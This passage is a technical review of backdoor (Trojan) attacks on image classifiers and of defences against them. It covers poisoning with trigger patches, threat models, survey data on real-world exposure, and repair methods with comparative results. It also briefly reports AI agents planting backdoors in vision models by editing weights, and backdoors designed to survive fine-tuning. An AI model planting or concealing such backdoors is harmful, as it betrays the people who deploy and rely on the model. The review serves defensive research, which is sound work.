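# Practical limits on defending vision models against backdoors: clean data, compute, informed attackers and transfer between tasks

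## What is a backdoor, and what does a defender have to work with?

A backdoor is behaviour hidden in a trained machine-learning model that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. An attacker plants it during training or by altering the finished model. The model works normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing gives its owner no reason for suspicion. Many researchers also call a backdoor a "Trojan".

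Backdoor attacks on image classifiers date from 2017, when Gu and colleagues published BadNets. They added a small patch to some training images and relabeled those images as a class of their choice. The resulting classifier assigned that class to any image with the patch. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, traces the later development of backdoor attacks. Later triggers include patterns blended faintly into the whole image, natural-looking reflections, and physical objects such as sunglasses and earrings.

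A backdoor attacker plants a weakness in a model and chooses what triggers it. This differs from an adversarial example, an input with small, calculated changes that exploit a weakness already present in an honestly trained model. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, explains in *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* that a trigger must be rare in normal use, or the model will misbehave in front of its users and reveal the attack. Its example is a model that tells soldiers from civilians but classifies anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian.

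### A worked example

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Suppose an attacker takes 500 training images from classes other than airplane, such as cat and truck, stamps a white square in the corner of each, and relabels them all "airplane". Airplane is the target class, which the attacker wants the model to predict. The poisoning rate, the share of training examples the attacker has altered, is 500 / 50,000, or 1%.

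*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) defines a separate poisoning ratio for each class. The airplane class now holds 5,000 real airplanes and 500 poisoned images labelled as airplanes, so its ratio is about 9%. A defender who inspects the data one class at a time therefore has a better chance of finding the poisoned images than the overall ratio of 1% suggests.

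Training needs no sabotage for the attack to work. The trainer minimises the usual sum of prediction errors, which in this case has two parts:

total loss = (loss on 49,500 clean images with true labels) + (loss on 500 stamped images labelled "airplane")

The model can easily reduce the second part by learning the white square. The square almost never occurs in the clean images, so learning it barely increases the first part.

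Two measurements describe the result of an attack. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model labels correctly. A successful attack keeps it close to that of a model trained without the backdoor. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs for which the model gives the output the attacker intended. In this example, if we stamp the square on the 9,000 test images that do not show airplanes and the model labels 8,910 of them "airplane", the ASR is 99%.

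Guo and colleagues exclude the target class when they calculate the ASR, but *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a probability over the whole test set. One in ten CIFAR-10 test images belongs to the target class, so a clean model would have an ASR of about 10% under the second definition and close to zero under the first. An ASR of 10% after a defence can therefore mean that the defence succeeded completely or failed partly, depending on the definition.

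A victim class is one whose images the attacker wants the model to mislabel. In the example above, every class except airplane is a victim class, but an attacker might want only trucks to be mislabeled as airplanes. An attacker who cannot change labels can use a clean-label attack, which alters only images that already belong to the target class. Vassilev and colleagues consider this more realistic, though it typically requires more poisoned examples.

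The defender has a trusted clean set of 2,500 images believed to be free of poison, equal in size to 5% of the training set. The defender does not know the trigger, the target class, or whether the model has a backdoor. Measuring accuracy on the 2,500 images cannot show whether it does, because none of them contains the white square. Guo and colleagues distinguish the clean images a user needs to check accuracy from a further clean set for finding and removing backdoors. A defender with only 2,500 images has to divide them between the two purposes or use the same images for both, which biases the accuracy check.

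### What the attacker controls

The attacker in the example controls only some of the training data. They might post altered images where a company will later collect them. This is the most common route in the research literature, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which covers an IARPA programme on backdoors that began work in 2020. It also leaves the defender the most evidence, because the poisoned images are in a dataset that the trainer can examine.

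A stronger attacker controls the whole training process. Guo and colleagues consider a customer who lacks the resources to train a model and pays a third party to do it. A dishonest contractor can choose the data, labels and training settings, and can write a loss function that makes the backdoor easier to implant. The customer receives the finished model and may never see these choices.

Other attackers can add a backdoor without taking part in training, by altering the weights (the numbers a model learns) or the architecture (the structure that connects them). Someone might download a popular model, edit it and upload the result. Abbasi and colleagues also describe attacks on the hardware, in which flipping a single bit in memory can be enough to implant or activate a backdoor. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) describes a laboratory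 demonstration in which AI agents put backdoors into models that take both images and text as input, without any training, for under $30 each.

An architectural backdoor is hidden in a component such as an activation function or a pooling layer, both standard parts of an image network. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) describes these backdoors as able to survive fresh weights and retraining on clean data. This is a serious problem for any defence that adjusts weights, because the malicious part is not in the weights.

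### When a defence acts, and what it does

Defences can act at four points. Before training, a defender can search the dataset for poison. One method, Activation Clustering, groups the training images by the model's internal responses to them, in the hope that the poisoned ones form their own cluster. During training, a defender can change the learning procedure. Reese and colleagues describe a defence that trains one model to learn the suspicious association between trigger and label, and a second to learn features independent of it.

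After training, the defender has only the finished model to work on. Neural Cleanse, an influential defence of this kind, uses trigger inversion, which searches for a pattern that would push images into each class in turn. It then compares the patterns to judge whether one looks like a planted trigger. Finally, when the model is in use, a defender can check inputs as they arrive. STRIP superimposes other images on the incoming one and measures how much the predictions vary. Predictions that barely change are suspicious, since a trigger tends to override everything else in the picture.

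These methods also differ in what they deliver. Backdoor scanning, as in Neural Cleanse, tests whether a model has a backdoor. Input filtering, which includes both STRIP and the search for poison in a training set, tests individual images. Repair changes the model to remove the backdoor, usually by pruning or retraining it using the trusted clean set. A correct scan may leave the owner with a model they cannot use, while a filter leaves the backdoor in place and so must work every time.

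Someone who downloads a model can usually defend against a backdoor only after training or when the model is used, because the training run is over and the dataset may be secret or too large to check. Reese and colleagues say the TrojAI programme concentrated on finished models because many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and can see little or none of the training data. A customer who can only send queries to a model on someone else's server has even fewer options and is largely limited to filtering inputs.

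Someone who downloads a model can regain a little control by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own data. They still have no control over the original training run, and Vassilev and colleagues note that attackers have designed backdoors to survive fine-tuning of a model's last few layers.

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, found that nearly 60% of the defences act after training and 33% during it. Defences that act before training, or that combine stages, are rare. Abad and colleagues object that this emphasis neglects the stages where defence is more effective, since a defender who starts after training must assume that the attack has already succeeded. The objection is fair for organisations that train their own models, but a defender who downloads a trained model can't act at the earlier stages.

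### Four common assumptions

Abbasi and colleagues list four practical constraints on defenders: limited trusted clean data, limited compute, attackers who adapt, and the need for defences that work across vision tasks. Many published defences are designed as if these constraints did not exist.

The most common assumption is that the defender has a trusted set of clean data. Abad and colleagues call this assumption standard in the literature and adopt it in their experiments. Whether it is plausible depends on the defender. A company that photographed and labelled its own products may have thousands of suitable images, while someone who downloaded a model for a specialised task may have very few.

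Computing time is easy to overlook when the test model is small. One scanning method trains a second classifier to recognise backdoored models, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that this requires first training thousands of example models. That is feasible for networks that take minutes to train, but less so for large ones.

How well a defence works can also depend on what the attacker knows. A defence may work well against attacks that predate it but fail against an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and designs the backdoor to survive it. Researchers publish their methods, often with code, so it seems unwise to assume the attacker doesn't know them.

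The remaining assumption is that the model gives one label per image. An image classifier computes a score for each class and reports the class with the highest score. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a position, a class and a confidence score. A semantic segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel. An attacker can target one object or region in the output of a detector or segmentation model and leave the rest correct, so a defence that looks for a change in the whole image's label may have no such change to detect.

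### How realistic is the threat?

In the current edition of the NIST taxonomy, from March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues write that poisoning attacks are "difficult to mount in the real world" because they require control over training. A backdoor is more demanding than other forms of poisoning, since the attacker must also get the trigger in front of the model later.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) gives the best available figures on how often attackers could have such access. It reports a survey of 271 people working with AI in industry. Of these, 71.6% said outsiders could not access their training data, and 6.6% said it was publicly accessible. Only 4.7% exposed both their training data and the inputs to the deployed model, and a classic backdoor attack needs access to both.

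Grosse and colleagues also compared published attacks with practice. Of 32 backdoor papers, 20 had the attacker alter between 10% and 30% of the training data, and the other 12 assumed less than 10%. Few survey respondents took 10% to 30% of their training data from public sources, where a stranger might tamper with it. Most who answered used no public data or a share outside that range. Even these shares overstate the danger, because an attacker will seldom control an entire public source. A poisoning rate of 1%, as in the CIFAR-10 example, is therefore easier to justify as realistic than the rates in most of the papers.

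Third-party models seem to give attackers more opportunities. In the same survey, 48.1% of respondents said they fine-tune such models, about ten times the share who exposed both training data and inputs. Grosse and colleagues recruited respondents through social media, professional groups and personal contacts, and 70 of the 271 left some questions unanswered, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The gap suggests that the risk to people who download models deserves the attention it gets, though the survey doesn't show how many of those models contain backdoors.

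The public record on that question is thin. Vassilev and colleagues describe three real poisoning incidents: Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016, attempts to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, and mislabelled ransomware on the VirusTotal malware-scanning service. All three systems kept learning from new data after release. None was a vision model, and the descriptions mention no hidden trigger. *Trojan force* (Sawers, 2026) explains that researchers in the TrojAI programme made the backdoored models themselves to test whether others could find them. A case from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, comes closer to everyday use. According to the copy in PromptRiskDB's *Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning Models in Mobile Apps*, researchers identified 54 Android apps that were vulnerable to a backdoor attack, though the case is classed as an exercise.

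Criminals upload malicious models, but the known examples are conventional malware. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), researchers describe reporting real samples to Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. One contained a reverse shell, a program that gives a remote attacker control of the victim's computer. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on the site in November 2026 found five malicious ones. They carried a Windows trojan and tampered chat templates, the text files that format a conversation for a language model.

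There appears to be no public record of an attacker using a backdoored vision model against a real victim, but such attacks could have gone unnoticed. The weights of a backdoored model are ordinary numbers in an ordinary file, so a malware scan could miss them, and a victim who noticed a single misread image would probably put it down to error. Attackers may also have easier options. Someone who can persuade people to run a malicious file gains control of their computers at once, and has little need for anything as elaborate as a trigger. We can't tell from the evidence so far which explanation is right.

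## How do repair methods use a small set of trusted clean images?

The defender in the CIFAR-10 example has a finished model that labels any image with a white square "airplane", and 2,500 trusted images without the square. A full repair would keep the loss low on clean images and raise it on the attacker's task, so that a stamped cat no longer comes out as an airplane. Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, write this as one objective:

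minimise (loss on clean images with true labels) − (loss on stamped images labelled "airplane")

The defender can compute the first term from the 2,500 images, but computing the second requires the trigger and the target class, which the defender doesn't have. Repair methods either omit the second term or replace it, and each choice depends on an assumption about how backdoors work inside a model.

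### Plain fine-tuning

The simplest repair leaves out the second term. The defender fine-tunes the model on the clean images as ordinary training data, usually at a low learning rate, and hopes that the backdoor is fragile enough to fade as the weights change.

Wei, Liu and Zha found that fine-tuning a CIFAR-10 model on a trusted clean set of 5% of the training data cut the attack success rate of a BadNets patch from 95% to 1.5%. Against Blended, an attack that mixes a faint picture into the whole image, fine-tuning only cut the rate from 99.9% to 96.1%.

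Fine-tuning on clean images changes a backdoored model's weights very little because the model already fits those images well. Its clean loss is close to zero, so the gradient is too, and training changes weights in proportion to the gradient. Zhu, Wei and colleagues observed this in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* when they fine-tuned a model with a Blended backdoor for 100 passes through the clean set. The ASR fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%, and the size of the weights in the last convolutional layer hardly changed.

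More data would not necessarily help. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned four backdoored models on all the clean training images and then followed the straight line from the old weights to the new ones:

weights(t) = old weights + t × (new weights − old weights)

This gives the backdoored model at t = 0 and the fine-tuned model at t = 1. For most of the attacks, the backdoor still worked at t = 1. Continuing along the same line slightly past t = 1 sharply reduced the ASR and barely raised the clean loss, so fine-tuning had moved the weights in a useful direction but not far enough.

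### Pruning quiet channels

Another approach is to find and delete the part of the model that holds the backdoor. Each layer of an image network consists of channels (many papers call them neurons), which respond to different visual features. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) assumed in *Fine-Pruning* that a backdoor uses spare channels, which stay dormant on clean images and activate only when the trigger appears.

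One repair method runs the clean images through the model and records each channel's average activity. It deletes channels one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy on the clean images drops below a set limit. It then fine-tunes the remaining network on the clean images.

A toy model has two classes, cat and airplane, and three channels. Channel A responds to fur, B to wings and C to the white square. The cat score is A and the airplane score is B + C.

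| Image | A | B | C | Cat score | Airplane score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Clean airplane | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Stamped cat | 2 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 5 |

If half the clean images are cats and half are airplanes, the three channels' average activities are 1, 1 and 0. Channel C is the least active, so the defender deletes it. The stamped cat now scores 2 for cat and 0 for airplane, and the predictions for clean images don't change.

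Plain fine-tuning would not remove the backdoor from this model. The gradient for the weight connecting C to the airplane score is the prediction error multiplied by C's activity, which is zero on every clean image, so the weight never changes. Liu and colleagues give this as the reason fine-tuning alone can leave a backdoor intact.

Now suppose the model has only two channels, and B responds to wings with a strength of 2 and to the square with a strength of 5. The cat score is A and the airplane score is B. A stamped cat still scores 2 for cat and 5 for airplane, but A and B both have an average activity of 1 on clean images, so the ranking doesn't single out B. Deleting B removes the backdoor but also leaves clean airplanes with a score of zero for both classes, so the model has to guess. If it guesses right half the time, accuracy on clean images falls from 100% to 75%. Fine-tuning would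 at least change B's weights, since B is active on clean airplanes, but minimizing the clean loss doesn't require weakening B's response to the square.

Liu and colleagues tested pruning on face, speech and traffic-sign models, and had to remove between 68% and 82% of the channels in the last convolutional layer before the backdoor stopped working. A defender can't identify that point without the trigger. Stopping when accuracy had fallen by four percentage points reduced the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. Fine-tuning after pruning lowered the rate for speech to 2% and restored the lost accuracy.

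Later evidence casts doubt on the dormant-channel assumption. Zhu and colleagues tested pruning alone against eight attacks on a version of ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network. The ASR stayed above 97% for seven of them, while accuracy fell to between 75% and 85%. When they then fine-tuned the pruned models, the ASR dropped below 22% for all but one attack, often far lower than with fine-tuning alone. One plausible explanation is that pruning damaged the models' fit to the clean images, which raised the loss enough for fine-tuning to change the weights.

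### Pruning channels that are sensitive to weight changes

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) looks for suspicious channels by altering the model instead of the images. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) multiplied each channel's weights by (1 + δ) and its bias, the constant added to its input, by (1 + ξ), and searched for the small values of δ and ξ that caused the most errors on clean images.

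Backdoored models lost accuracy faster than clean ones under this treatment, and most of their errors were predictions of the target class, although no image contained a trigger. Wu and Wang attribute this to a dormant channel like C in the first toy model. Its output on clean images is near zero, but a slightly larger weight or bias can activate it. A defender can therefore observe some of the backdoor's behaviour on clean images, without the trigger.

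ANP uses this to choose what to delete. It gives each channel a mask value m between 0 and 1, multiplies the channel's weights by it, and solves

minimise over m: α × (clean loss) + (1 − α) × (worst clean loss under small weight changes)

The constant α sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. Channels that make the model easy to disrupt end up with low mask values, and the method deletes those below a threshold without retraining the model. It learns one mask value per channel, and ResNet-18 has 4,810 channels compared with 11 million weights, so there are few values to learn. Wu and Wang used only 500 clean images. They cut the attack success rate below 4% for all six attacks they tried, while accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 points.

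ANP relies on the assumption that channels serving the backdoor are more sensitive than channels serving the ordinary task, which doesn't hold reliably. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) found that the Trojan attack, which uses an optimised trigger, still had an attack success rate of 100% on CIFAR-10 after ANP. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the threshold is the problem, since a value that suits one attack may not suit another. The defender has no triggered images to tune it with.

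Plain fine-tuning can also revive a backdoor that an earlier step, such as pruning, had weakened, as Lin, Liu and colleagues warn in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, fine-tuning after ANP raised the ASR of a low-frequency trigger, a smooth pattern spread across the image, from 26% to 63%, though it lowered the ASR of several other attacks. To keep the backdoor from returning, Lin and colleagues penalise large gradients during retraining, but their full method still left an average ASR of 47% on CIFAR-10 in tests by Iwahana and colleagues.

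### Distillation from a fine-tuned copy

Neural Attention Distillation (NAD; Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) keeps all the channels and is meant to change where they respond. It first fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model on the clean images. This copy becomes the teacher, and the original model is the student. The student then trains on the same images to predict the true label and to match the teacher's internal attention maps.

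An attention map shows which parts of an image a layer responds to. To compute it, the method squares the activity of every channel at each position and adds up the results. The student's loss is

loss = (classification loss) + β × (difference between the teacher's and student's normalised maps)

with the difference summed over several layers. The clean images are used twice, first to make the teacher and then to compare it with the student.

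NAD assumes that fine-tuning has already weakened the backdoor in the teacher. Li and colleagues reported that NAD reduced the average ASR over six attacks to 7.2%, with a 2.7-point loss of accuracy, while fine-tuning alone left it at 37.4%. But they set β separately for each attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack can't do. Fine-pruning left an average ASR of 67% in the same tests. Li and colleagues suspect this was because their small network had so few channels in its last convolutional layer that clean and backdoor behaviour shared them, as in the second toy model.

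A teacher made by plain fine-tuning can also keep a backdoor that fine-tuning did not remove. In tests by Wei and colleagues, NAD left the Blended attack with an ASR of 97.7%, slightly worse than fine-tuning alone. Against the low-frequency trigger, NAD reduced the ASR to 48%, compared with 78% for fine-tuning.

### Fine-tuning that forces larger weight changes

If plain fine-tuning stalls because the clean loss is too low, a defender can change the objective so that the weights have to move. FT-SAM, the method of Zhu and colleagues, does this with sharpness-aware minimisation, an existing training technique. It minimises the worst loss among nearby sets of weights, instead of the loss at the current weights:

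minimise over w: the maximum of L(w + ε) over small weight changes ε

At each step, the method uses a batch of clean images to find the change ε to the weights w that most raises the loss on those images. It calculates the gradient at w + ε and uses it to update the original weights w. This gradient is much larger than in plain fine-tuning, so the weights move away from their starting values.

FT-SAM also allows larger changes to larger weights. Zhu and colleagues compared channel activity with and without triggers and found that the channels most affected by a trigger tended to have large weights. The method relies on this being generally true. On CIFAR-10, it cut the average ASR over ten attacks to 2.5% with no loss of average accuracy, and cut the ASR of the Blended attack to 4.9%.

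Distance-driven detoxification, presented at the ICCV computer vision conference in 2025, applies the lesson of the straight-line experiment directly. Wei and colleagues push the weights as far as possible from their starting values while the clean loss stays under a limit:

minimise −(distance from the starting weights) + λ × max(0, clean loss − limit)

The clean images now act as a constraint, and they affect the weight updates only when the loss on them reaches the limit.

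The method measures distance only in the final linear layers, because moving every weight would make the model overfit the small clean set. It also keeps the overall size of those weights fixed. Otherwise, training could increase the distance by scaling them all up, which would leave the highest-scoring class the same and the backdoor in place.

The method assumes that the backdoor survives only near the starting weights. Wei and colleagues argue that those weights sit at a minimum of the backdoor loss, so this loss should rise roughly with the square of the distance from them. The argument is valid only close to the start, and it predicts no rise in directions where the loss is flat, which an informed attacker might exploit. In their main tests, the method cut the ASR of Blended to 0.2% and that of the low-frequency attack to 1.3%, lowering accuracy by about one point in each case. The balance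 between the two terms matters, however, because raising λ from 10 to 40, which puts more emphasis on clean loss, increased the ASR of Blended from 0.2% to 23%.

### Trigger inversion followed by unlearning

Unlike the methods so far, *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) tries to find out what the trigger looks like. It was introduced to repair models as well as scan them. For each class, it searches for a pattern that makes the model assign other images to that class, relying on the shortcut the attacker has built. Getting the model to label cats and trucks as ships normally requires changing much of the picture, but if airplanes are the attacker's target, a small square is enough to get them labeled as airplanes.

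The defender suspects that a class with an unusually small pattern is the backdoor's target. To repair the model, the defender adds the recovered pattern to clean images, keeps their true labels and retrains on them. This gives an estimate of the missing second term. The clean images provide the backgrounds for the search and the correct labels for retraining.

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, that it works on any image and that the attacker targets only a few classes. If many classes have shortcuts, none stands out in its scan. Results against other kinds of trigger are erratic. In tests by Wei and colleagues, a model with a Blended backdoor had exactly the same accuracy and attack success rate before and after Neural Cleanse, which suggests that the scan flagged nothing and the model was not retrained. In the same tests, the method cut the low-frequency attack's success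 rate to 1.4%, but in tests by Zhu and colleagues it left the success rate of the same type of attack at 99%.

The 2025 method of Iwahana and colleagues searches inside the model, using the list of numbers that enters the final layer. For each class, it finds the smallest single shift that, when added to this list for every clean image, makes the model predict that class. Because the final layer is linear, this is a convex quadratic problem, which a standard solver can solve exactly. A class with an unusually small shift is again the suspected target. The method then fine-tunes the model to give the true labels even when the shift is added. The trigger must have a small and fairly consistent effect inside the model, but it can be large in the image.

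Iwahana and colleagues identified the target class by measuring how many standard deviations each class's shift lay below the average. On CIFAR-10, the true target was at least 2.35 standard deviations below in every attack, and no class in a clean model was more than 1.48 below, so a threshold of 2 separated them. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, one class in a clean model was 2.45 below, so they raised the threshold to 3.5. A defender with a new dataset wouldn't know where to set the threshold without clean models for comparison. With these settings, the repair left average ASRs of about 2.4% on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

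Amula, Samavedam and colleagues, in *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation*, use Neural Cleanse only to identify the target class. They then fine-tune the model with a penalty on shifts in its internal activations towards that class. They consider the target class reliable, but not the trigger that Neural Cleanse reconstructs. The target class could be correct even when the scan flags nothing, since picking the most suspicious class is easier than deciding whether it is suspicious enough to flag.

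### Adversarial fine-tuning

Neural Cleanse reconstructs a trigger and then trains against it. Adversarial fine-tuning repeats the two steps, so that the search adapts as the model changes. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, express it as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: the maximum, over changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ C, of (1/n) Σ L(f_θ(x_i + δ), y_i)

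The model f has weights θ, the clean images x_i have true labels y_i, and C limits the size of the change δ. The inner loop keeps the model fixed and, starting with δ at zero, adjusts δ step by step to raise the average loss over the clean images. The outer loop then updates the weights so that the model gives the true labels despite δ, and the process starts again.

The same δ applies to every image, as a trigger would, whereas ordinary adversarial training finds a separate change for each image. The inner loop pushes predictions away from the true labels without aiming for a particular class, so the defender doesn't have to know or guess the attacker's target. In the CIFAR-10 example, something that acts like the white square should be one of the easiest ways to cause such errors, because the attacker trained the model to respond to the square. The method assumes that the backdoor offers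 an easy way to cause errors and that a limited change to the input can activate it.

Simply alternating the two loops worked badly. When Zeng and colleagues tried it 20 times with an existing method for finding shared changes, the ASR varied widely between runs and fell slowly and erratically. One reason is that the most damaging δ depends on the weights, so each outer step makes the last answer out of date. Their algorithm, I-BAU, accounts for this by adding a term to the gradient:

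total gradient = (effect of θ on the loss) + (effect of θ on δ) × (effect of δ on the loss)

The second part would be zero if the inner loop had found an exact peak, where small changes to δ no longer affect the loss, but in practice the search stops before reaching one. Zeng and colleagues describe trigger inversion followed by unlearning as a special case of their problem, in which the defender solves the two halves separately.

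A single δ is a poor stand-in for triggers that differ from image to image. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, therefore let each clean image have its own change. Their argument begins with an inequality:

backdoor risk ≤ adversarial risk

The backdoor risk is the share of non-target images that the model assigns to the target class when the trigger is added. The adversarial risk is the share of non-target images that the model misclassifies under at least one allowed change. If the allowed changes include the trigger, every image that counts toward the backdoor risk also counts toward the adversarial risk, so the backdoor risk cannot be higher than the adversarial risk.

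Whether small changes to an image include adding a white square depends on how the defender measures size. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a white square can change a pixel by as much as 1. If the defender limits the change to any single pixel, the limit must be 1 to allow the square, and that limit also allows every possible image. A limit on the Euclidean norm, the square root of the summed squared changes, can allow the square and still exclude many other images. A 3 × 3 square in three colours changes 27 values, so its norm is at most √27, or about 5.2, compared with about 55 for the largest possible change to a CIFAR-10 image.

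Training against every allowed change to an image is wasteful and lowers accuracy, because most of these changes have nothing to do with the backdoor. SAU keeps an untouched copy of the backdoored model and concentrates on changes that cause the copy and the model under repair to make the same wrong prediction. These include any trigger that works on both models, since it makes both predict the target class. SAU trains the model under repair to give the true label for the changed images, or at least to disagree with the copy. Its search for these changes is approximate, so a low loss at the end of training doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone.

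### Results in recent comparisons

Two papers from 2025 compared several of these methods. Each cell below gives the average ASR after repair, with clean accuracy in brackets, both in per cent. The averages cover six attacks. A dash means the paper did not test the method.

| Repair | CIFAR-10, 10% poisoning (Iwahana and colleagues) | GTSRB, 10% poisoning (Iwahana and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, 1% poisoning (Amula and colleagues) |
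|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7 (93.7) | 99.0 (94.2) | 93.3 (92.0) |
| Plain fine-tuning | – | – | 64.6 (93.2) |
| Fine-pruning | 19.6 (93.5) | 65.4 (94.8) | – |
| ANP | 49.3 (89.9) | 59.4 (84.2) | – |
| NAD | – | – | 34.5 (89.1) |
| FT-SAM | 2.0 (92.9) | 34.1 (94.6) | 30.8 (93.0) |
| I-BAU | – | – | 7.4 (84.4) |
| SAU | 1.1 (90.0) | 0.1 (92.9) | – |

The two adversarial methods, I-BAU and SAU, have the lowest ASRs here but reduce accuracy. Against the Trojan attack, I-BAU's clean accuracy fell from 93% to 64%, much more than its average drop. SAU loses much less, about four points on CIFAR-10 and one on GTSRB.

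FT-SAM seems almost ideal in the first column and much weaker in the other two. On GTSRB, a BadNets patch still had a 100% attack success rate after repair. On CIFAR-10 with 1% poisoning, Trojan still succeeded 88% of the time, although Iwahana and colleagues measured 2% at 10% poisoning. Amula and colleagues note that many defences struggle at low poisoning rates, but the two papers built their attacks separately, so the rate may not account for the whole difference. The first column is probably too optimistic, because 1% is the more realistic rate.

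Measured results can differ as much between laboratories as between repair methods. Three papers tested fine-pruning against Blended on CIFAR-10, all with 10% poisoning, a 5% clean set and a version of ResNet-18. After the repair, Zhu and colleagues measured an ASR of 8% and Iwahana and colleagues measured 14%, which suggests that fine-pruning nearly removes this backdoor. But Wei and colleagues, in the distance-driven detoxification paper, measured 99%, which suggests that it has little or no effect.

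## How much trusted data does a repair need, and of what kind?

Most of the repair results so far come from tests with a trusted clean set of 5% of the training data. That is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10, but about 64,000 for ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The percentage also doesn't show how many examples the defender has of each class. The table gives total counts, with the average per class in brackets.

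| Dataset | Classes | Training images | 1% | 2.5% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 500 (50) | 1,250 (125) | 2,500 (250) |
| GTSRB | 43 | 39,209 | 392 (9) | 980 (23) | 1,960 (46) |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 12,812 (13) | 32,029 (32) | 64,058 (64) |

At ten seconds per image, a person could check 500 images and their labels in under an hour and a half, but 32,000 would take about 89 hours.

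### Pivotal tuning

Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, designed a repair method to work with less data. Pivotal tuning copies the backdoored model and trains the copy on the trusted images, while the original, called the pivot, stays fixed. The copy's loss has three parts:

loss = (classification loss) + λ₁ × (similarity to the pivot's internal representation) + λ₂ × (distance from the pivot's weights)

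The first part keeps the copy accurate on the trusted images. The third part keeps its weights close to the original ones, so it retains most of what the model learned from the full training set.

The second part uses the list of numbers that the model computes for an image just before assigning a class. The method averages these lists over the trusted images of each class to get that class's centre. It then compares the direction from one centre to another, such as from cat to airplane, in the copy and in the pivot. It penalises the copy when the two directions are similar, and also when the copy's own class centres lie in similar directions.

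The copy therefore has to represent cats and airplanes in a new way. The classification loss moves the trusted images to suitable new positions, but none of these images contains the white square, so nothing moves the stamped cats along with the airplanes. Lukas and Kerschbaum expect this to separate the stamped images from the target class.

Distance-driven detoxification, described in the last section, pushes weights away from their starting values, whereas pivotal tuning keeps them close. The two approaches are compatible if a small change in the right direction is enough to break a backdoor. They also measure distance over different weights, because detoxification changes only the final layers.

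Lukas and Kerschbaum tested six poisoning attacks on ResNet-18. They stopped each repair before accuracy fell by more than two percentage points, and counted a model as repaired if the attack success rate (ASR) was 5% or less. The defender doesn't know which attack to expect, so the table gives the highest ASR remaining after repair among the six attacks, in per cent.

| Repair | CIFAR-10, 1% | CIFAR-10, 2.5% | CIFAR-10, 5% | ImageNet, 1% | ImageNet, 2.5% | ImageNet, 5% |
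|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal tuning | 4 | 3 | 3 | 48 | 5 | 3 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 64 | 13 | 13 | 66 | 24 | 23 |
| Neural Cleanse | 95 | 95 | 95 | 83 | 77 | 62 |
| NAD | 100 | 95 | 98 | 86 | 86 | 84 |
| Fine-pruning | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 98 |

Pivotal tuning repaired every model with 500 CIFAR-10 images or about 32,000 ImageNet images. The next best method was ordinary fine-tuning with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Extra data barely helped fine-pruning in the worst case, which suggests that it is limited by how it chooses channels to delete rather than by a shortage of images.

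These figures come from single runs, and some of the backdoors were weak even before repair. An attack that warps the image succeeded only 29% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 20% on ImageNet. The attacker also altered only 50 to 500 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10. Poisoning more images makes a backdoor harder to remove, though Lukas and Kerschbaum found that it also makes the backdoor easier to detect.

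The same recipe was less successful on CLIP, a much larger model that learns from images paired with text. With 1% of the ImageNet training images, pivotal tuning could not remove most backdoors within the two-point limit, and a full repair lowered accuracy by up to eight points.

### Smaller clean sets

Many defenders would struggle to collect even 50 images per class. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) tested sixteen repair methods with 2, 10 or 100 images per class. On CIFAR-10 that is 20, 100 or 1,000 images in total, compared with the usual 2,500. The paper's 122,236 experiments covered eight attacks, three datasets, four network architectures and three poisoning rates, with ten random draws of the clean images at each size.

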